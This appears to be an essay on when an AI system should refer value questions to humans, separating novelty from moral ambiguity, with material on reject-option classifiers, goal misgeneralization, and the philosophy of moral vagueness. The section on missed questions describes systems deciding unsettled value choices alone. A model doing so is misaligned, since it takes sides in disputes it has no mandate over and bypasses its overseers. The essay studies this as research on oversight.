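# Telling value ambiguity apart from novelty in AI decision-making

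## Novel choices and unsettled choices

AI systems now make many decisions that people used to make, and some of those decisions depend on values as much as on facts. One common proposal for keeping people in charge is that a system should act alone on routine matters and consult a human where human values give no clear answer. IVY's *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025) gives the example of one person's right to play music and a neighbour's right to quiet, where no fact decides between them. The essay suggests that machines could apply the rules that people work out and "kick the hard cases back to us". This would require the machines to recognise the hard cases.

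Researchers most often propose unfamiliarity as the signal that an AI system should ask for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), a theoretical paper on agents whose mistakes may be impossible to undo, recommends that an agent recognise unfamiliar situations and turn to a mentor. This can help because models often behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those they learned from, and a mentor can help the agent avoid a disaster it has never seen. But this tests whether a situation is beyond what the system has learned to handle, which is a different question from whether people's values settle the choice. Novelty and value ambiguity occur without each other often enough to need separate names.

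A machine-learning system learns from examples, and its *training distribution* is the range of situations those examples came from and how often each kind occurs. Many systems also learn from a *reward model*, a second model that developers train on human judgements to score how good an output or action is. A reward model returns a score for any option, even if the people who supplied the judgements never considered anything similar or disagreed with each other about it. *Asking* means the system refers the choice to a human instead of deciding.

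A choice is *novel* to a system if it is unlike the choices in that system's training data, so the same choice can be novel to one system and familiar to another. A choice is *unsettled*, or value-ambiguous, if human values, as far as anyone can now tell, do not determine which option is acceptable, even when all the facts are known. Whether a choice is unsettled depends on people's values and does not vary between systems. A *contested* choice, one on which people disagree, is often unsettled too, but the disagreement is only evidence of this, because some of the people disagreeing may be wrong.

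### Four cases

Neither property implies the other, and each of the four combinations has clear examples.

| | Settled | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Stopping for a pedestrian | A dying parent asks for help to die |
| **Novel** | Putting a newly invented poison in a reservoir | Creating beings engineered to want servitude |

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, used both of the familiar cases in MoralChoice, a survey they gave to 28 large language models (LLMs, systems that learn from text and produce it). In the first case, a driver approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the street can either slow down and wait or accelerate and hit them. The researchers had GPT-4 draft 1,142 scenarios of this type and removed the duplicates. Three annotators per scenario then voted on whether one action was clearly preferable, and 687 scenarios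 remained after both steps.

In the second case, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her end her life. It belongs to a set of 680 scenarios in which neither action is clearly preferable. The label has weaker support here because "ambiguous" mainly reflects the researchers' own judgement in designing the set. They wrote 100 hard cases by hand, had a language model produce similar ones, and removed duplicates and incoherent cases. Few people would dispute their judgement about the mother's request, though someone with firm convictions about assisted dying, in either direction, would still say that the question has an answer. The question counts as unsettled under the definition above because nothing now available shows which of these people, if any, is right.

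The question remains unsettled even though it is familiar. The MoralChoice scenarios have been public since 2023, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, still uses the mother's request as an example of high ambiguity. A broad set of recent training text probably includes the arguments about assisted dying many times, and may include this scenario.

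Suppose a chemist makes a poison nobody has made before, and the choice is whether to put it in a city's reservoir. No training example mentions the substance, but there is no need to consult anyone about the choice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, already covers new substances. According to *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, an explainer from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as one, whether or not the treaty lists it. The treaty text, also published by the OPCW, defines toxic chemicals by what they do to living things, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". A treaty is law and not a survey of moral opinion, but most people would reason about the reservoir in a similar way, judging the act by its purpose and effect, which are the same whether or not the molecule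 is new.

The fourth cell is harder to fill, because a choice that nobody has faced leaves little record of what people think about it. Creating engineered servants is a fair candidate. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that, all else equal, people ought not to create AI systems that matter morally and want only to serve, while Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building them. The case is less remote than it was in 2007. The Decoder quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as writing "We are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient" (a being with moral interests of its own). In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that aligning a system with human goals could itself mistreat the system if it merits moral consideration. The case is not entirely novel to a language model that has read such papers, but the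 choice is new to everyone in one respect, because the training text cannot contain a record of people making it about real beings and living with the result.

Novelty also comes in degrees, and the degree depends on which differences count. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, the host Daniel Filan points out that the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that keeps growing, is longer almost every day than it has ever been. Strictly, then, almost every day is unlike all earlier ones. Armstrong, who studies how concepts extend to new conditions, accepts this. He describes a continuum with a car in a new colour at one end, which is trivially still a car, and at the other end changes so deep that it is "really not clear what to do". He answers the blockchain worry by saying that human judgement readily tells relevant changes from irrelevant ones. That seems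 true of people, but which differences are relevant depends partly on what people value, so it is hard to measure novelty first and think about values afterwards.

Novel choices may still be unsettled more often than familiar ones. Armstrong gives the example of human rights, which he thinks have been fairly easy to extend because the line between human and non-human is mostly clear. The line is unclear for embryos and fetuses, and they are the subject of some of the fiercest disputes, even though the topic is old. He suggests that the concept of human rights would have become more complicated if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers. A large enough change in the world can therefore unsettle a question that used to be easy. A system needs an estimate of how much more often novel choices are unsettled.

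Machine learning researchers have long made a similar distinction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can abstain and pass a case to a human expert, and describes two grounds for abstaining. In *novelty rejection*, the input is too unlike anything in the training data. In *ambiguity rejection*, the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer, and more data may not help, because examples with different answers overlap in some regions. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) draws the same line. Novelty concerns P(X), how common inputs like X are, and overlap concerns P(Y|X), how the answers Y are spread for a given X. A model of one need not contain information about the other. As Hendrickx and colleagues note, some outlier detectors capture only the first, and a standard classifier such as logistic regression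 estimates only the second.

The match with the four cells is imperfect. A broken sensor can produce an input unlike anything in training without raising any question of values. Ambiguity rejection also covers cases where the model is too simple to capture the pattern, or where the data leave out a feature that would have decided the answer. An unsettled choice is therefore one of several possible reasons for overlapping answers.

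### Needless questions and missed questions

A system that can consult a human can make two kinds of mistake. It asks a *needless question* when it consults a human about a settled choice, and it *misses a question* when it decides an unsettled choice alone.

A needless question takes up a person's time and delays the action. If such questions are frequent, people will probably start approving whatever the system suggests without reading it, and then even the useful questions won't help. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that a model that can abstain saves labour because humans have to step in only in a small number of cases. A model that almost always abstains loses this benefit and is of no practical use, however accurate its few answers are.

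A system that fails to ask about an unsettled choice takes one side of a dispute it had no mandate to decide. A doctor or judge who does this affects only their own cases, but a widely used system may repeat the same decision wherever the question comes up. Scherrer and colleagues found that four of the models they tested, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2, all favoured refusing the dying mother, each with a probability of at least 75 per cent. These are old models, and the survey pressed them to choose, so the result shows which way they leaned but not that they would have failed to ask if they could. A system that acted on that leaning without consulting anyone would steer most families the same way. In other settings the harm may be permanent, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses the word "catastrophes" only for errors that nobody can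 repair.

Needless questions are also easier to notice than missed ones. Someone who receives a needless question knows at once and may complain, but when the system fails to ask a question it should have asked, no one receives a message that would reveal the error. Developers who adjust a system in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it ask less, regardless of which error is more common.

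A system that asks for help when it is unsure may not ask at the right moment. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) reports a test in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The coin that ends the level was always at the far right during training, but was elsewhere in the test. The agent could call on an expert program whenever its own probabilities over actions showed high uncertainty. It mostly called when it reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the real change from training. The help still improved its results, so the calls at the wall were late but not useless. CoinRun involves no dispute about human values, since the designers plainly want the agent to get the coin. But if an agent can be unsure at the wrong moments even when there is a known right answer, it is hard to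 be confident that its uncertainty will be better timed when there isn't one.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the two errors add up. A system faces 1,000 choices. Of these, 100 are novel, and 10 of those are unsettled. Of the 900 familiar choices, 45 are unsettled.

| | Settled | Unsettled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| **Novel** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
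| **Total** | 945 | 55 | 1,000 |

Suppose the system detects novelty perfectly and asks about every novel choice. It asks 100 questions, of which 10 concern unsettled choices and 90 are needless. It asks about 10 of the 55 unsettled choices, or 18 per cent, and decides the other 45 alone.

Novelty is somewhat informative in this example. One in ten novel choices is unsettled, compared with one in twenty familiar choices, and 100 questions asked at random would have caught only five or six unsettled choices on average. The rule still misses most of the unsettled choices, because there are so many more familiar choices than novel ones.

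If only 9 of the 900 familiar choices were unsettled, the same rule would catch 10 of the 19 unsettled choices, more than half, but 90 of its 100 questions would still be needless. If all 100 novel choices were unsettled, along with the original 45 familiar ones, no question would be needless, but the system would still miss those 45. Whether asking about every novel choice is a good policy therefore depends on the share of novel choices that are unsettled and the share of familiar choices that are unsettled, and a novelty score doesn't measure either.

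Plain accuracy doesn't help to choose between rules either. A system that never asks is right about whether to ask in 945 of the 1,000 cases, the settled ones, but it misses all 55 unsettled choices. The novelty rule scores lower, with 865 correct. A sensible comparison has to count needless questions and missed unsettled choices separately, and weight each by how serious it is.

"Needless" is a little too strong for some of the 90 questions. People may have settled a choice without the system knowing what they settled on, and asking is then a good way to find out. The mentor in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives this kind of help. Asking works in these cases because people already have an answer. They have none for the 55 unsettled choices, and a system that checks only for novelty would miss 45 of those. A better novelty detector would not find them, since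 the example already assumes a perfect one, so the system needs some other evidence to tell whether a choice is unsettled.

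## Moral ignorance, vagueness and indeterminacy

A value question may be unsettled because people have not found the answer, because it concerns a borderline case of a moral word such as "permissible", or because there is nothing to settle it even though no borderline case is involved. The evidence needed to show that a choice is unsettled depends on which of these reasons applies. They can look alike because people hesitate or argue in all three cases.

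*Moral ignorance* is not knowing the answer to a moral question that has one. Many people in the eighteenth century thought slavery permissible. They were wrong, and the question had an answer even while they argued about it. Ignorance of ordinary facts can also prevent someone from reaching a moral verdict. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and moral vagueness*, imagines that Batman knows it is wrong for the Joker to press a button if, and only if, the button is connected to explosives, but cannot find out whether it is. Batman lacks only a fact about wiring, so his case differs from an unsettled choice, which stays open even when the facts are known.

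Moral ignorance makes a choice unsettled only if everyone shares that ignorance. Someone who has missed the right answer can learn it from others who can show that it is right. A choice counts as unsettled if nobody can now show which answer is right, even if a right answer exists and someone will later find it.

*Moral vagueness* occurs when moral terms have borderline cases. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, supposes that you can save either your friend or some strangers. You may choose your friend if there are only a few strangers, but not if there are a great many, and no exact number seems to mark the limit. Thirteen strangers might be a borderline case. Someone with different moral views will put the borderline cases elsewhere, and a few theories have none. A utilitarian who thinks we must always produce the most pleasure, and that pleasure can be measured exactly, has a precise answer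 for every number. Vagueness does not always involve a quantity. For example, if a morally responsible agent is someone who is rational, governs themselves and can act on moral considerations, then a person with two of these capacities may be a borderline case.

Some questions may lack an answer without being borderline. Suppose a town council can fund either a hospice or a youth club, and after a full inquiry neither seems better. The two may not be equally good either. If they were, an extra £10 for the youth club ought to make it the better choice, and it is hard to believe that £10 would decide the matter. Dougherty gives the similar example of comparing Michelangelo's creativity with Mozart's, and some philosophers call such options "on a par". Dougherty also mentions duties that leave the particular act open, such as a duty to help others that does not specify whom. The philosopher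 John Broome rejects a separate category for hard comparisons of this kind, holding that they are cases where "better" is vague.

*Moral indeterminacy* is the absence of any fact that settles a moral question. Some philosophers think borderline cases of vague terms have no answer, which would make them one kind of indeterminate question. Others think these cases have hidden answers and involve a peculiar kind of ignorance. The disagreement begins with the sorites paradox.

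### A moral sorites

A *sorites* (from the Greek for "heap") is an argument that moves by harmless-looking steps from an obvious truth to an obvious falsehood. Dougherty's case of the friend and the strangers yields one:

1. It is permissible to save your friend rather than one stranger.
2. For any number n, if it is permissible to save your friend rather than n strangers, it is permissible to save your friend rather than n + 1 strangers.
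3. Therefore, it is permissible to save your friend rather than a million strangers.

Premise 1 covers one stranger. Applying premise 2 once extends the permission to two strangers, applying it twice extends it to three, and applying it 999,999 times extends it to a million. Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion, and premise 1 is hard to give up, so premise 2 seems to be the problem.

Rejecting premise 2, however, also has a consequence that is hard to believe. Let P(n) stand for "it is permissible to save your friend rather than n strangers". In classical logic, denying that P(n) always implies P(n + 1) is equivalent to asserting that for some n, P(n) is true and P(n + 1) is false. There would then be a particular number of strangers at which adding one more turns a permissible act into a wrong one.

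The problem arises wherever a moral status depends on something that changes gradually. Dougherty's survey *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* describes a human zygote developing in an artificial incubator. It seems permissible to terminate the single cell to spare a cat, and one more millisecond of development never seems to make the difference. But the zygote will become a three-year-old child, so the same reasoning would allow someone to kill the child to spare the cat. In a more everyday example from Schoenfield's *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (2016), Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for 30 seconds, or 31.

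### Three accounts of the borderline zone

Epistemicists hold that there is a sharp line and that nobody can know where it is. Perhaps you may save your friend rather than sixteen strangers, but not rather than seventeen. The philosopher Timothy Williamson gave the best-known explanation of why nobody can know, which he developed for words like "bald". On his account, a community's overall use of a vague word fixes exactly what the word applies to, and a tiny shift in usage would move the boundary. Someone who guessed the boundary correctly could easily have made the same guess in a community whose usage made it false, so the guess is true by luck and isn't knowledge.

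On the semantic account, the vagueness is in language. Speakers have never decided exactly how "permissible" applies, and many precise meanings fit what they have decided. On one of these meanings the line falls after twelve strangers, and on another it falls after twenty. Saving your friend rather than two strangers is permissible on all of them, while saving your friend rather than thirteen is permissible on some and wrong on others. This also gives a reply to the sorites. Premise 2 is false because it fails on every precise meaning, but it fails at different numbers on different meanings, so no one can truly say of any particular number that the line is there.

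The third account puts the vagueness in the moral facts themselves, which philosophers call *ontic* vagueness. Schoenfield borrows a test for this from the metaphysician Elizabeth Barnes. Vagueness is ontic on this test if it would remain even for people who knew everything and spoke a perfect language, one with exactly the words needed to describe completely how things fundamentally are.

| Account | Is there a sharp line? | What would remove the blur? |
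|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Yes, but nobody can know where | Knowledge that people cannot get |
| Semantic | Not until speakers choose one | A more precise language |
| Ontic | No | Nothing |

Different accounts of vagueness can apply to different words. Dougherty notes that someone could treat "kitten" as semantically vague and still think the vagueness of a biological category such as "feline" lies in the world.

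### Schoenfield's argument

Schoenfield argues that people with a certain view of morality have to accept the ontic account. The view is *robust moral realism*, on which moral truths are necessary and hold independently of how anyone thinks or talks. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Robust moral realism is true.
2. Some moral terms are vague.
3. If this vagueness is not ontic, it comes from human language or from human ignorance.
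4. It does not come from language alone.
5. It does not come from ignorance.
6. Therefore, moral vagueness is ontic.

Schoenfield assumes the first two premises for the sake of the argument. The third follows fairly naturally from Barnes's test, since vagueness that a perfect language and complete knowledge would remove presumably comes from lacking one or the other. Schoenfield allows that some mixture of the two might not fit this division. Premises 4 and 5 need the most argument.

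The case for premise 4 begins with an imaginary community called Liberal, whose members use "permissible" slightly more generously than we do. In the example, they readily call it permissible for a parent like Darryl to look away for 50 seconds, while we call it impermissible. On a *shifty* view, their word has a slightly different meaning from ours, so what they say is true. On a *rigid* view, small differences in usage don't change a word's meaning, so what they say is false.

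Schoenfield argues against the shifty view with a story about Cheryl and her partner, who are trying to decide whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". They find that the abortion counts as permissible on every precise meaning consistent with local usage, and conclude with relief that it is permissible. Someone could sensibly use this method to settle whether a person is bald, but a moral realist should find it absurd to settle a question about abortion this way.

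The rigid view avoids the anthropologist problem, but its defenders have to explain why small changes in usage don't change the meaning of "permissible" even though they change the meanings of "red" and "bald". Schoenfield considers two explanations.

*Reference magnetism* is the idea that words tend to refer to the most natural groupings in the world, even when people misapply them a little. "Electron" would still refer to electrons if speakers made slightly different mistakes about which particles were electrons. If a single precise moral property is the most natural candidate, "permissible" refers to it and is not vague. Suppose instead that several candidates are equally natural, with cut-offs between 30 and 40 seconds for Darryl. If usage can break the tie, the view is shifty again. If it cannot, "permissible" would stay vague even in a community that agreed without hesitation about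 every case. No improvement in language could then make the word precise, so Schoenfield concludes that the vagueness is ontic.

The other explanation is *conceptual role semantics*, on which a moral word refers to whatever best fits its role in practical reasoning. In Ralph Wedgwood's version, "better than" refers to the relation that makes it correct to prefer one act to another. If "better than" is vague, that is probably because it is indeterminate which relation makes the rules for reasoning with it valid. Schoenfield then argues that (A) a realist should expect a perfect language to contain words for the properties and relations that make such rules valid, since a description of the world without them would leave out morality, and (B) if it is indeterminate which properties and relations these are, the words for them will lack precise boundaries even in the perfect language. By Barnes's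 test, that makes the vagueness ontic.

Schoenfield's main point about Premise 5, which concerns ignorance, is that Williamson's explanation of why the line is unknowable relies on shifty meanings. If small changes in usage can move the boundary of "permissible", Cheryl could in principle still learn the answer from the anthropologist. Roy Sorensen, another epistemicist, instead says that borderline truths are unknowable because nothing in the world makes them true. But his explanation works only for contingent truths, and moral truths are plausibly necessary. On a third proposal, something like a lottery determines which precise meaning a vague word has, but Schoenfield asks why anyone considering an abortion should care about its result.

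A realist could still say that each of these cases has an ordinary answer that people happen not to know. Schoenfield replies that this view denies moral vagueness instead of explaining it, because ignorance alone does not make a term vague. For example, "star" is not vague just because nobody knows how many stars there are.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that ontic vagueness exists. Schoenfield does not defend ontic vagueness, which some philosophers consider incoherent, and accepts that a reader who finds it intolerable could instead reject robust realism or moral vagueness.

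### Replies to Schoenfield, and two other views

The anthropologist example has attracted the most criticism. Abasnezhad (2019), in *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness*, argues that the survey could not settle a real borderline case. If most people clearly apply "permissible" to the abortion, their rules for the word already cover it, and Cheryl was just unsure of the rules. If people are divided, the data only confirm that the case is borderline. It would also be vague how large a majority is needed to settle the question.

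This seems right about borderline cases, but it answers only part of the complaint. In Schoenfield's story the data show that the abortion was never borderline, and it seems absurd that Cheryl could learn this from a survey of word use. Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, reports an objection by John Hawthorne that goes further. Hawthorne says the story assumes that anyone who learns which property "permissible" picks out will automatically know whether a given act has that property. A person could know which property it is and still have to work out whether the act has it. Wen also rejects the anthropologist argument and develops a shifty account meant to be compatible with at least a minimal form of moral realism.

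Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, accepts that moral words are rigid (he calls them "stable") but argues that they can still be semantically vague. On his version of conceptual role semantics, people move from "this act is wrong" to blaming whoever did it, and "wrong" refers to whatever property makes that move most rational. How people apply "wrong" to particular acts does not affect what it refers to, so the anthropologist's data are irrelevant.

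Vagueness arises because more than one property may qualify as what "wrong" refers to. Suppose it is borderline wrong to amputate an innocent bystander's arm to save five people. Then there are two precise properties, wrong₁ and wrong₂, and the amputation has only the first. Sud finds it "incredible" that it would be determinately more rational to blame people for acts that are wrong₁ than for acts that are wrong₂, or the reverse. If neither is determinately more rational, nothing settles which property "wrong" refers to.

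That leaves Schoenfield's steps A and B. Sud objects that what a word refers to can be indeterminate even in a language about the most fundamental things. He invents two words, "elecuark" and "quarton", and stipulates that one refers to electrons and the other to quarks, without saying which is which. It is indeterminate whether a given electron is an elecuark, but this does not make electrons themselves vague. A fair test for ontic vagueness should therefore use a language in which every word has a determinate referent, and Schoenfield's argument does not show that vagueness would remain there. Abasnezhad raises a related objection that step B assumes what it is supposed to prove, because only someone who already believes in ontic vagueness would expect the vagueness of ordinary language to persist in a perfect one.

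I think Sud has the better of this exchange on the narrow point,

 but the position has a price. It requires a great many precise moral properties, one for every place where a line could fall. These must either be fundamental themselves or follow from some moral theory that nobody has yet discovered. Sud admits that neither option may appeal, though he points out that any realist who treats moral vagueness as semantic has to accept one of them.

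Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, argues that the recent objections to an epistemicist treatment of moral vagueness fail, and that thinking about the sorites can inform ethics itself. Two worries in Dougherty's survey apply to any such view. If one extra stranger can make the difference between a permissible act and a wrong one, people may start to wonder whether permissibility matters as much as they thought. Some philosophers also hold that a moral fact must be able to guide action, which an unknowable fact cannot do. According to MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, rival nonclassical theories of meaning also imply unknowable boundaries, although he sketches a theory that avoids them.

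All of this assumes that moral judgements describe something. *Expressivists* think these judgements express practical attitudes, such as disapproval, which makes it hard for them to say what is special about a borderline case. Gamester proposes that someone who judges a question indeterminate takes it to be *inquiry-resistant*, meaning that the ordinary, non-moral facts do not warrant a verdict either way, given the correct moral principles. On his fuller definition, a moral claim is determinately true if, for every reasonable inquirer, it is the only stable verdict that moral inquiry could in principle lead them to. A question is indeterminate if neither the claim nor its denial meets this standard. On this view, deciding which questions are indeterminate is itself moral reasoning, and nobody can do it from a neutral position outside morality.

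A person deciding whether to consult others does not need to resolve this dispute first, because epistemicists, semantic theorists and believers in ontic vagueness all expect a well-informed person to be unable to establish whether thirteen strangers are too many. The accounts differ, however, over what agreement and disagreement can show.

### Disagreement and indeterminacy

People often dispute questions that have answers. Some moral disputes rest on factual ones, such as whether capital punishment deters crime, and others come from partiality or ideology. In one of Gamester's examples, Eric reasonably but falsely believes that Darryl's daughter will explode if Darryl looks away for more than 20 seconds. Eric thinks looking away for 30 seconds is plainly wrong, but he would change his mind if that one fact were corrected. Fran has the facts right but thinks the freedom children gain when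 nobody is watching is well worth any added risk. If she is wrong about that, moral ignorance explains her disagreement, and the disagreement gives no reason to think the question lacks an answer.

Some realists have nevertheless used vagueness to explain part of the moral disagreement that remains once people know the facts. Dougherty's survey raises a difficulty for them with the example of Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is losing interest in string. Two people might hesitate over whether Cornelius is still a kitten, but they would probably soon agree that he is a borderline case. If a moral question is vague, ideal judges should be able to agree on that too. Some realists reply that such judges would fail to agree on a verdict but would not disagree, since neither would assert what the other denies. If so, a bitter dispute between two confident sides is rather weak evidence of a borderline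 case. Shared hesitation is better evidence, although ignorance also makes people hesitate.

The inference fails in the other direction too, because people may agree on a question that has no answer. Suppose everyone came to say, without hesitation, that you may save your friend rather than twelve strangers but not rather than thirteen. If usage fixes the meaning of "permissible", their agreement has made the word precise, and twelve is the limit for them. On the rigid view that Schoenfield classes as ontic, the word would be as vague as before, and everyone would be treating an indeterminate question as settled. An epistemicist could say that the true limit is nineteen and the whole community is wrong.

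The age of adulthood is a similar case. Where the law sets it at eighteen, most people are content with that, but nobody thinks a person's maturity changes overnight on their eighteenth birthday. Agreeing on a legal age settles who may sign a contract, but not when a young person becomes mature enough to be fully responsible for what they do.

Under Gamester's definition, a question is indeterminate if two reasonable people would reach opposite verdicts on it and keep them however far they inquired. A survey does not measure this kind of disagreement, since most respondents have inquired very little.

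### Open texture

None of these examples depends on novelty. Thirteen strangers would be a borderline number even if people faced the choice every week. But there is one way novelty itself can leave a choice without an answer.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in *Verifiability* (1945) that most empirical concepts have *open texture*, meaning that they may be clear in every case so far, but no definition covers every case that could arise. One of his examples is a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Nobody was unsure how to use the word "cat" before, but past usage does not settle whether it applies to this creature. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness and called it something like the possibility of vagueness. Speakers can make a vague word more precise, but they cannot set rules in advance for possibilities that nobody has imagined.

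The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is less clear. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart considered a toy car with an electric motor. The people who made the rule wanted peace in the park and were thinking of ordinary traffic. They had never weighed that peace against the pleasure of children with electric toys, so neither their aims nor the word "vehicle" settled the question.

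People can also be sure that a word applies but unsure what to do, or the reverse. Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in 1958, asked about a Second World War truck that local patriots want to put in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to keep it out. Conversely, if someone invents a motorised stretcher, people may be unsure whether to call it a vehicle but have no doubt that it may enter the park to fetch an injured child.

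Experiments suggest that ordinary people consider both a rule's text and its purpose when judging whether someone has broken it. *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) found that text had more influence overall. Purpose had more effect in conditions that favoured spontaneous judgement, and people kept closer to the text in conditions that favoured analysis. The same person may therefore give different answers on different occasions when a rule's text and purpose conflict.

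Most new things do not create a gap of this kind. The rule forbids a car model released this morning as clearly as it forbids last year's, and it plainly allows a new design of kite. A delivery robot the size of a suitcase, rolling along the paths at walking pace, is harder to classify. The rule-makers had in mind vehicles that were large, noisy and dangerous all at once, so they never had to decide which of these features mattered. The robot has wheels and a motor but is neither loud nor very dangerous, so applying the rule to it requires that decision.

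New cases seem to become unsettled mainly when they separate features that used to occur together. Beings engineered to want servitude are an example. Objections to servitude have mostly concerned people who would rather be free, so there was little need to ask how much of the wrong lay in overriding their wishes and how much in the servitude itself. The newly invented poison in the reservoir raises no such question, because it would kill people and that reason for condemning it applies in full. A new question may also be open out of ordinary ignorance, because nobody has thought about it yet, and some thought may show that people's existing values can answer it.

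Open texture does not go away as a case becomes familiar. People will get used to seeing delivery robots on the park's paths, but whether the robots should be there will remain just as unsettled until the park's managers decide. Their decision closes the question for the next robot that arrives.

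## What a human answer does when values do not settle the choice

When the park's managers decide whether delivery robots may use the paths, their decision settles the question rather than reporting an answer they found. A vet who tells you how much pain your dog is in is reporting a fact and may be wrong about it, because the dog's pain is the same whatever the vet says.

When a system asks a person a value question under moral ignorance, the answer is evidence about which option was acceptable all along. Under moral indeterminacy, the answer is a decision, which can make an option acceptable or at least authorise the system to take it. The person may use the same words in both cases ("go with the first one"), but the system should handle the two answers differently. It can weigh evidence against other evidence and discount an unreliable source, whereas a decision counts if the right person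 made it, even if many outsiders would have decided otherwise.

### Answers as evidence

Suppose a system that buys food for a canteen has some money left over. It can pay a supplier to stun fish before killing them, or give the money to a food bank. Assume we know what fish feel but not how much their suffering counts. The system gives a 30 per cent probability to the view that it counts a great deal and 70 per cent to the view that it hardly counts. One of these views is correct, but nobody can yet show which.

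A common proposal is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. Each moral view gives each option a score for how strongly it favours that option. The system multiplies each score by the probability of the view, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend this rule for cases where the scores of different views are comparable. With invented scores, the canteen's choice looks like this:

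| | Fish matter greatly (30%) | Fish hardly matter (70%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stun the fish** | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| **Food bank** | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Stunning wins, although the system thinks it is probably the worse option, because so much is at stake if fish do matter.

Now the system asks an adviser who, it believes, gets such questions right three times in four, whichever view is true. The adviser says that fish hardly matter. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they matter greatly falls from 0.3 to

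(0.3 × 0.25) / (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75) = 0.125.

Stunning now scores 12.5 and the food bank still scores 20, so the food bank wins. The adviser has not changed how much fish matter, and a second adviser with a better argument could reverse the result. Only an adviser's reliability matters, whether or not the canteen is their business, but reliability is hard to estimate because nobody has a list of correct ethical answers to check their advice against.

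The calculation also assumes that the two views measure value in the same units, and nothing in either view guarantees this. Suppose we write the first view's scores as 10 and 2 instead of 100 and 20. The order of the options and the ratio between their scores stay the same, but the expected scores are now 3 for stunning and 14.6 for the food bank, so the recommendation flips even though we have no new information.

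Where views share no common scale, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose rescaling each view's scores to have the same variance, so that no view dominates just because its numbers are large. If we measure the variance over these two options alone, this means following the more probable view, which favours the food bank. That seems fair, but it ignores the possibility that fish matter a very great deal, which is what made stunning attractive. Some views also do not supply suitable numbers. A person who thinks lying is always wrong may rank every lie below every honest answer without knowing by how much.

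### Indeterminate oughts

More evidence cannot help if there is no answer to find. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) starts from a case in which you may have promised Mary your vote for party president, and then learn that Fred has much better policies. If you can't remember whether you promised, you are ignorant of a fact, and a recording of the conversation would help. In Williams's variant, a recording would be useless because you already remember every word, but the words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly too drunk to bind yourself nor clearly sober enough.

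If promises must always be kept, you "objectively" ought to vote for Mary if and only if you promised to, but that doesn't help you decide. You need what Williams calls a *decision ought*, advice that a person in your position can act on.

Such cases may arise because moral rules contain vague words, such as "promise", "kill" or "person". People also bring vagueness into morality by making promises, contracts and laws. If a plumber agrees to install a pipe "safely", the borderline of "safe" becomes a moral matter, even if the basic moral rules were precise.

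Other cases arise from the way moral considerations combine. You could donate a bag of goods to a charity for homeless people or to one for the arts. You may know exactly how much good the donation would do at each and still find no definite way to weigh a night off the streets against a child's chance to paint. Williams follows Broome in treating this as indeterminacy. He adds that morality lets people give their own interests more or less weight, so if it is indeterminate whether a future person who will be harmed is you, it can be indeterminate whether the act that harms them is heroic self-sacrifice or assault.

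Moral indeterminacy need not make it indeterminate what we ought to do. For instance, a rule about promises might say that borderline promises never bind. But the moral sorites suggests that any such rule will still leave some cases where what we ought to do is indeterminate.

On the simplest treatment, indeterminacy is a form of uncertainty, so whatever we say about uncertainty applies to it too. But if you know that no fact settles whether you promised, it seems out of place to wonder about it or look for clues. Epistemicists reply that there is a hidden fact, but Williams shares Schoenfield's worry that Williamson's version requires the meaning of moral words to shift with usage, and their meaning doesn't seem to. Williams thinks that on the best version of this treatment, indeterminacy is a basic feature of the world and we should still respond to it with ordinary uncertainty. For example,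 people who believe the future is open are still uncertain whether floods will stop tomorrow's trains.

Even this version leaves open what the uncertainty is about. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if some condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, the condition is borderline, and the alternative is worth 0.8. If the uncertainty is factual and you split your confidence evenly, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5 and you should take the alternative. If the uncertainty is about morality, Williams would not average, because he thinks doubts about which moral view is correct don't affect what a person ought to do. The outcome is then worth either 1 or 0, and you cannot tell which. He would presumably reject the canteen's calculation for the same reason. He is inclined to call the uncertainty factual, but knows of no compelling argument either way.

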